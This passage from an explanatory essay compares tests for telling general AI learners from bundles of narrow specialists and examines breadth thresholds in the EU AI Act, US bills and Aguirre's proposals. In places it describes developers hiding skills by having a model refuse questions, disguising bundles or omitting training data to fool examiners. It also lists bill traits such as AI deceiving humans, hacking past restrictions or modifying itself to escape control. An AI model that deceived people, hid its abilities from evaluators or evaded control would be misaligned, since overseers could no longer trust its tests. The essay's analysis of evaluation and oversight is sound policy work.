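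The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on every repeated try and related question, their average was 85.8%. With a pass mark of 90%, all five would pass on the first measure, but their average would fail on the second. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

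Most of that drop needs no special explanation. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop isn't a sign of memorisation either, because the original questions were also new and unpublished. An examiner would have to compare scores on published questions with scores on fresh variants to detect memorisation. The exam also overstates how often models fail at simple things, since Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries.

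### Tasks that need two domains at once

A bundle can split some two-domain tasks into separate steps, such as translating a contract and then passing it to the legal specialist. A patent dispute over a drug may be harder to split, because the lawyer's reading of "substantially pure" determines which impurities the chemist should look for, and the chemist's findings may make a different reading more plausible.

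The examiner first tests each domain separately. If a system is right 90% of the time in law and 90% in chemistry, and the errors are independent, it should get about 81% of tasks that need both right. A general learner should come close to that. A fixed bundle should come close only when the task splits into separate legal and chemistry parts, and should fall well below 81% when the specialists have to keep revising each other's work. An extensible bundle should behave like a fixed one until it trains a specialist for the combination.

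A broadly trained model should do well on combinations of domains that are common in its data. Patent law and chemistry is a common pair because many people do that work and write about it. An examiner would learn more from a rare pair, such as tax law and dance notation.

A developer can prepare for the popular pairs. A bundle could also pass because its orchestrator is a capable general model, so the examiner should test the orchestrator without its specialists.

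### Removing one component

The examiner can also switch off part of a system and see which domain scores fall. In a bundle, removing the legal specialist should sharply lower the law score without changing the chemistry score. In a single model, removing a part that many skills share should lower many scores.

If $d_j$ is the number of points lost in domain $j$, the effective number of domains affected is

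$$K = \frac{\left(\sum_j d_j\right)^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}.$$

A loss of 80 points in law alone gives a $K$ of 1, and a loss of 40 points in each of ten domains gives 10. A loss of 60 points in law and 5 in each of the other nine gives about 2.9. The examiner has to remove several components in turn, because a single removal could switch off a bundle's router, which would also affect all ten domains. A typical bundle would have one component with a $K$ near 10 and ten with a $K$ of 1.

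The results for a single model are less predictable because training can make its skills easy or hard to separate. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, removed some of the experts from a mixture-of-experts model to fit it on contest hardware. The resulting agents still scored 87.2% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.6% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. But Frieder also trained the reduced model further, which could have restored lost skills. A proper removal test would score the model before any retraining and would also include fields such as law and chemistry.

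Removing parts of a system shows whether its skills share those parts, but not whether the system can learn, because a general learner may store each skill separately. If someone deleted the program that Astra wrote for moving patrols, Astra would probably play worse only where there were patrols. The most useful part to remove is the one that builds new skills, if the system has one.

A company could disguise its bundle as one model by making every specialist depend on a shared module, so that removing the module would break them all. The examiner would need access to the system's internals to detect this.

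### Design and training records

With that access, the examiner can directly answer several questions on which the other tests give only indirect evidence. A log of which model files ran for each request shows whether ten specialists are ten models or one model with ten sets of instructions. An inventory of the training data shows whether it included a given domain. Release records show whether the system gained specialists over the past year, and whether software or engineers built them. The foundation had to infer from a colour code that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but a search of the training data would have shown whether it had.

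Records cannot replace testing, because knowing how a system works does not establish how well it performs. Reynolds gives the example of legal-research companies that advertised their tools as free of invented facts because the tools were designed to retrieve real documents. A later evaluation found invented material in more than 17% of answers. Likewise, even if records show that a model never trained on dance notation, a test is needed to find out whether the model would learn it.

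The two work best together because the examiner can use the records to choose a domain that the training data lacks, then run the secret test there.

A dishonest developer can leave data out of the inventory, or slightly retrain ten copies of one model so that their files no longer match. Even an honest developer may not have all the records. A company that builds a bundle from other companies' models usually controls the router and the logs but not the training data, so the regulator would need records from every supplier.

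### Predictions for each type of system

The table assumes that the developer has not cheated and that the examiner allows an hour for each test unless it says otherwise.

| Test | General learner | Fixed bundle | Extensible bundle | Broadly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret domain | Passes or comes close | Fails | Fails in an hour, may pass in a week | Passes if its training data included something similar |
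| Learning curve | Starts low, rises early | Stays low | Stays low, then jumps once a specialist is ready | Starts high in familiar territory and gains little |
| Close variants | Little change | Little change in its own domains | Little change in its own domains | Little change, unless it memorised the originals |
| Two domains at once | Near the level its separate scores predict | Near that level only if the task divides neatly | Like a fixed bundle until it trains a specialist for the pair | Near that level for common combinations |
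| Removal of one component | Many domains suffer if the skills share parts | One domain suffers, or all if the router goes | One domain suffers; without the builder, new learning stops | Many domains usually suffer |
| Design and training records | Secret domain absent from the training data, so a pass there means it learned | Separate models and no means of adding more | Separate models and a service that builds new ones | One model with data from every tested domain |

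## What a breadth threshold regulates

Whether a regulator needs any of these tests depends on the harm that a breadth threshold should prevent. A bundle and a general learner with the same skills are equally worrying if the concern is what people can do with a product today, but the difference between them matters more than their current skills if the concern is what a system could learn by next month. The European Union's AI Act and several American bills all refer to breadth, but they apply it to different things.

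### What a rule could aim at

A legislator might want to limit a product's reach, meaning everything a customer can do with it. A product that handles chemistry, purchasing and law could help one malicious person through every stage of a plan that once required accomplices. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes this risk in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, his 2025 essay against building AGI. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to break the law. A product that replaces the chemists is just as dangerous with ten models inside as with one, so a domain count works fairly well for limiting reach. Its main weakness is giving every domain the same weight, although one dangerous domain can matter more than nine harmless ones.

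A rule could instead concern the range of a single model's skills. When a thousand companies build products on the same model, a flaw in it can appear in all those products at once. Anyone who steals the model's weights also gets all its skills. Counting a product's domains is a poor way to find broad models. A bundle that passes tests in ten domains may contain no broad model, while a translation app that passes in only one may run on a model that could pass in all ten.

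If a breadth threshold is meant to restrict the ability to learn, the harm it should prevent is a system gaining a dangerous skill after inspectors have approved it. A domain count restricts fixed bundles of narrow systems, even though they cannot gain new skills, and lets through learners that have so far picked up only a few.

A domain count can also miss systems that assemble other systems. An orchestrator, or a program that trains specialists, might fail in all ten domains if an examiner tested it alone, because its only skill is organising or building systems that pass. Someone could use it to turn ten permitted parts into a product that no regulator had approved, and a count would detect the change only after the assembly.

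A rule about training applies before the model exists. It is meant to stop a company from ever possessing a dangerous model, which could be used internally or stolen long before a public release. A domain count requires a trained model to test, so regulators have to use something they can measure in advance, usually computing power.

### The EU's two definitions

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines models separately from the systems that people use. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and be something other companies can build into a variety of products. Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. Neither definition specifies a number of tasks or requires an ability to learn. The amendments that the European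 Commission proposed in November 2025 would leave both definitions unchanged.

A company would struggle to apply words like "significant" and "wide" to its own model, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission argues that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, which opens up more tasks than any other type of output.

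The simpler test is only a presumption. One example in the guidelines is a speech transcription model trained with $10^{24}$ operations. It produces text and its training compute is ten times the threshold, but it is not general-purpose because it does only a narrow set of tasks. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually broad. The law therefore defines breadth by performance, but in most cases regulators would judge it by training compute and type of output.

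A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A specialist with one billion parameters and five trillion tokens of data needs about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is under the line. Ten of them need $3 \times 10^{23}$ in total, but the guidelines apply the test to each model separately.

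Suppose a company sells those ten specialists behind one interface and uses a simple table to route requests. If each model is narrow, none is general-purpose. The product can serve a variety of purposes, but it is not based on a general-purpose model, so it is not a general-purpose system either. On a plain reading, a bundle with a domain count of ten can fall outside both definitions.

Few real bundles would fall into this gap. The router might be a small language model such as Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, using roughly $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Such a model would presumably count as general-purpose, and the product could then count as a general-purpose system based on it. The same applies if the company made its specialists by customising a general model. A legal specialist built from scratch could also exceed the compute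 threshold, and since it writes text, the company would have to show that its range of tasks is narrow. That could be difficult, because drafting contracts, summarising judgments and advising on dismissal are distinct tasks within a single domain.

A bundle that meets neither definition is still subject to other parts of the Act. The rules on sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit, apply no matter how narrow the software is.

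The Act comes closest to combining a count with a learning test in its rules on "systemic risk", which impose stricter duties on the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to fall under these rules if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds listed in Annex XIII, including how many tasks it can do without more training and how readily it learns new ones. The annex sets no threshold for either, and it applies to individual models, so a bundle of narrow models would not come under it.

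### American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however few domains it covers.

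News reports on the bill worded the main definition differently. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe a system that exceeds human cognition, with no mention of matching it. A system that equalled people in all ten domains but beat them in none would have a count of ten under "match or exceed" and zero under "exceed", so the choice of verb could decide whether the law covers it. The count would also depend on which people the system was compared with, since it might write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a lawyer.

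The words "can easily be modified" extend the definition beyond what a system can do now. They would probably cover a bundle whose maker had switched off five specialists for the test and could switch them on again in a minute. It is less clear whether they cover a general learner. A court might count a month of ordinary use as an easy modification, or it might decide that a system has not been modified at all if its weights are unchanged.

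The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", regardless of the system's breadth. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is hacking past restrictions. According to Roll Call, the traits also include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and changing the system's own functions.

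A law based on these traits would cover systems that a domain count misses. A program that did only AI research would have a domain count of one, but it could build specialists for the other nine domains. A fixed bundle could break the law because of a single biology specialist. A learner that had passed only three domains might be illegal because it modifies itself, depending on what "functions" means. The game-playing agents in Singh and colleagues' experiments rewrote their own notes and small programs while their weights stayed fixed, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the law covers them.

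Reason objects that the list would outlaw AI that companies already use. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their announcement that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Whether a doubling is "great" acceleration is debatable, but the trait also covers any amount of automation. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is compatible with Reason's objection because a law could leave most AI products alone and still ban the leading models. He has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a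 bill would target assembly without referring to breadth.

Earlier bills used breadth mainly to decide what the government should study. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a proposed federal testing programme that would look for systems able to match human cognition across most domains, operate alone for long periods and perhaps modify themselves to escape control. The bill's statement of purpose, reproduced on Congress.wiki, refers to "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". The two phrases could set quite different thresholds, since on a list of ten domains "most" means at least six and "virtually all" suggests nine or ten. Another 2025 bill, on AGI and national defence, covers AI with the "potential" to match human intelligence on most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50's summary. If a general learner and a fixed bundle both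 had a domain count of three, only the general learner could have that potential.

In December 2026 three members of Congress published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would regulate development directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The center could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft includes emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and a system that passes three domains today could have passed many more by then.

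### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is the most detailed of the campaign proposals. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would impose the strictest rules only on systems with all three. The *Appendixes* define strong generality as a wide scope, success on tasks that developers did not specifically train the model for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. No other campaign proposal explicitly makes learning part of its definition of breadth.

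Aguirre's examples of strong generality are GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games without being given their rules. On a list of fields such as law and chemistry, MuZero would have a domain count of zero. A fixed bundle with a count of ten meets the condition of wide scope but not the other two, so it is not strongly general if all three are required.

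The essay sorts systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have. A system with one property can be trained without permission. The developer of a system with two has to register with a national authority. If a system has all three, the authority has to approve a safety plan before training starts. Systems above a cap on computing power are banned until governments agree to raise it.

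A general learner could move up a regulatory tier by learning after release, even if its developer never changed the product. A general model counts as strongly intelligent only if it performs at expert level across a broad range of tasks. An autonomous learner that is expert in three domains would probably lack that property and have only the other two, so its developer would only have to register it. After a month of learning, it might have all three properties. Its developer would then have needed approval before the training run, which would already be finished.

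Aguirre is more lenient toward bundles. The essay would exempt "narrow" AI from the strictest liability, defining it as AI that developers designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited scope. To qualify, a developer would need a safety case that an agency or accredited auditor approves. Aguirre also welcomes composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI and "only the composite system as a whole" is highly general and capable. These systems must be under strict human control, meaning that people make the important decisions and developers can quantify the chance of failure. Aguirre would accept a very high domain count for such systems.

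Unlike the EU's line, the proposed cap on computing power adds up every computation that could have affected an answer, including the training of every model involved. The suggested limit is $10^{27}$ operations. Suppose ten specialists each took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train. The bundle could legally answer a question about law or chemistry that goes to only one specialist, since that uses a fifth of the limit, but not a question that needs all ten, since that comes to $2 \times 10^{27}$ operations, twice the limit.

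A bundle made from one general model could stay under the limit, although it is the more likely of the two to contain a general learner. If the original model took $8 \times 10^{26}$ operations and each of ten customised versions took another $10^{25}$, the total would be $9 \times 10^{26}$, because the shared training counts only once. The method makes it harder for companies to hide a large total behind many small models, but it does not measure how well any of them learn.

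A simpler alternative is to require breadth along with other conditions. The book that accompanies Simon Fraser University's website *What Should Governments Do?* proposes a trigger with four parts: capability, autonomy, scale of use, and access to outside systems such as banks or robots. To meet the capability condition, a system must be able to solve novel problems across diverse domains without specific training. That would exclude a fixed bundle, but a broadly trained model might meet the condition in fields close to its training data.

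The proposals compare as follows:

| Rule | How it describes breadth | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | A wide range of distinct tasks | Performance, usually presumed from computing power and type of output |
| EU, general-purpose system | Based on such a model and serves a variety of purposes | Design and performance |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, main definition | Human level in a broad range of domains or tasks, or easily modified to reach it | Performance, present or close at hand |
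| The same bill's precursor traits | No breadth needed | Particular abilities |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Human level in most domains | Performance |
| 2025 bill on AGI and defence | Potential for human level on most cognitive tasks | Potential |
| Draft SAFE AI Act, limits on growth | No breadth needed | The development process |
| Aguirre, strong generality | Wide scope, untrained tasks and new learning | Performance and learning |
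| Aguirre, exemption for narrow AI | Fixed and limited scope | Design |
| Four-part trigger | Novel problems in diverse domains | Performance without specific training |

### Three cases under a threshold of six

Suppose a country adopts a list of ten domains and applies strict rules to any product that passes at least six of them when it goes on sale.

A company offers a fixed bundle that passes all ten, so the rules apply. That is the right result if the country wants to control what customers can do with a product, but if it wants to control learning, it has restricted a product that cannot learn. The company can also escape the rules by withdrawing five specialists, which makes the remaining five no less capable or dangerous.

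Another company offers a general learner that passes three domains on the day of the test and eight after a month of use. If it gains the five domains at a steady rate, it adds one every six days and crosses the threshold with its sixth on day 18. If the next test came on day 30, the system would have been above the threshold but unregulated for 12 days. With a test every 90 days the gap would be 72 days, and with a yearly test it would be 347.

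Repeated testing also raises the question of which copy to test. Suppose every copy starts with the same three domains. One customer's copy learns chemistry and accounting, and another's learns translation and nursing. Each now passes in five domains, which is below the threshold. If the company then pools what the copies have learned and sends it to all of them, every copy passes in seven and exceeds the threshold, although nobody trained a new model. Holding the customers responsible under the law would overlook the company's role, since its decision to pool the skills took the copies over the threshold.

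A third company has a product that passes ten domains and splits it into two services with five each. Neither reaches the threshold. Work that combines two domains, such as law and chemistry, now needs both services if the split separates them. This affects 25 of the 45 possible pairs, since each service keeps only 10. But a customer who subscribes to both could write a short program that passes work between the services and get most of those pairs back.

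Regulators could count domains for a whole company instead of each service. That would prevent this split, but it would also cover a company that sells ten unrelated apps to ten groups of customers. It would not cover two companies whose services span five domains each. If someone else sells an orchestrator that connects their services, the regulator could count all ten domains against the orchestrator's seller. But if customers download a free orchestrator and run it themselves, no company offers more than five domains, although every customer can use all ten. Patchwork AGI would raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

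It would help to count services together when they exchange work automatically. Aguirre's method for totaling computing power similarly stops adding wherever a person has significantly changed the material that goes into a model. Under that rule, a chemistry service and a legal service would count as one if a program passes the chemistry results to the legal service, but not if a chemist rewrites them first. Companies might hire people to make trivial edits, so regulators would have to judge which edits are significant.

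Penalties for evasion would also deter some splitting. Sanders and Casar would punish attempts to circumvent their ban with up to 20 years in prison. Similarly, American banks have to report cash deposits above \$10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. But it is harder to show that a company divided a product to avoid a rule, since companies often sell software in parts for ordinary reasons.

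Different rules would treat the three cases very differently. The table assumes that the split product contains only fixed, narrow specialists:

| Rule | Bundle that passes ten | Learner that goes from three to eight | Two services of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count for each product at release | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Count for each product every month | Caught | Caught on day 30 | Missed |
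| Count for each company at release | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Learning test at release | Not caught | Probably caught | Not caught |
| EU definitions | Outside if every model is narrow, including the router | Probably inside if it writes text and is over the computing line | Same as before the split |

### When a count is enough

The case for counting domains is strongest when harm depends on what customers can do now. If a customer uses a bundle of narrow systems to plan a fraud, the number of models involved makes no difference to the customer or the victims.

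Publishing the list of domains also does less damage when the rule regulates how many domains a product covers. If a developer adds a competent narrow system for legal work because law is on the list, the product does now cover law, even though the addition doesn't show that it can learn. The count should therefore go up, unless the added system has only memorised the test questions.

A published list also has a legal advantage, because a company can test its product against the list before release and find out whether the strict rules apply. With a learning test based on secret domains, the company can only estimate the result. That uncertainty may be acceptable if failure leads to more paperwork, but it would be hard to defend in a law that carries prison sentences.

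Ability to learn is also an imprecise trigger on its own. GPT-4 is strongly general by Aguirre's definition, partly because it can learn, yet it scored only 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. A rule that covered every system that learns as well as GPT-4 would include many fairly weak models. The leading models of late 2026 would probably meet both a six-domain threshold and a learning test, so the choice between the two matters most for smaller products, such as a cheap bundle with many skills or a small model that learns quickly.

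The case against counting domains is strongest when the law is meant to keep AI within a range that people have approved, because a learner can move outside that range after the test. Raising the threshold would make this worse, since the learner could develop for longer before the rule applied. Lowering it to three would cover the learner, but also many harmless products, such as an office assistant that translates, summarises and keeps accounts.

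A domain count can also give companies a reason to hide a model's skills, for example by instructing it to refuse questions in five domains. If the rule concerns what customers can get the model to do, the examiner should try to get around those instructions, as a determined customer would. The examiner should test the model without those instructions if the rule concerns everything it is able to do.

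### Rules that combine a count with other evidence

A law could apply strict rules to a system that passes six listed domains *or* shows that it can learn new ones. Before the month of use begins, this law would already cover the bundle because of its count and the learner because of its ability. A law that required both would leave out the bundle and would cover the learner only once it passed six domains. Requiring both suits a legislator who fears only systems that are already broad and can still learn new domains. Aguirre's top tier is similar but also requires autonomy.

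Suppose the learning part uses ten secret domains with independent results, and a system triggers it by passing at least seven. A general learner with a 0.8 chance of passing each domain would trigger it about 88% of the time. A fixed bundle with a 0.1 chance in each would trigger it about once in 110,000 tries. A broadly trained model that is not a general learner, with a 0.6 chance in each, would trigger it about 38% of the time. That error may not matter much, because a model trained that broadly will often pass six listed domains and fall under the rule anyway.

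The count could also serve as a presumption that a company can rebut. Any product that passed six domains would start under the strict rules, but its maker could ask for lighter ones by showing that it is a fixed bundle. The maker would give inspectors the list of specialists, the router's design and the release records, and would promise not to add anything without notice. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence, as both the EU guidelines and Aguirre's exemptions do. It would not help with the learner that starts at three domains, so the law would still need a learning test for products below the threshold. Testing every small app would be expensive, so regulators might limit the test to products whose makers cannot show that their scope is fixed.

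Between tests, a regulator could require a company to report each new specialist system, each update that pools skills from different customers, and each listed domain that its system passes for the first time. The EU already requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This could help examiners choose domains that a model was not trained on, though the summary may be too general to show that a domain was left out. Suppliers of narrow models do not have this duty, so a regulator would need a separate rule to get the same information about a bundle.

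The draft SAFE AI Act's idea of limiting growth could also apply to a domain count. If a company had to stop and request a review whenever its system gained a second domain within a month, the learner that started with three domains would need a review on day 12, when it reached five. That is six days before it crossed the threshold. An extensible bundle that trained two new specialists in a month would face the same review. The limit would work only if the company kept testing its system in all ten domains, including those no customer had requested, because untested skills do not appear in the count.
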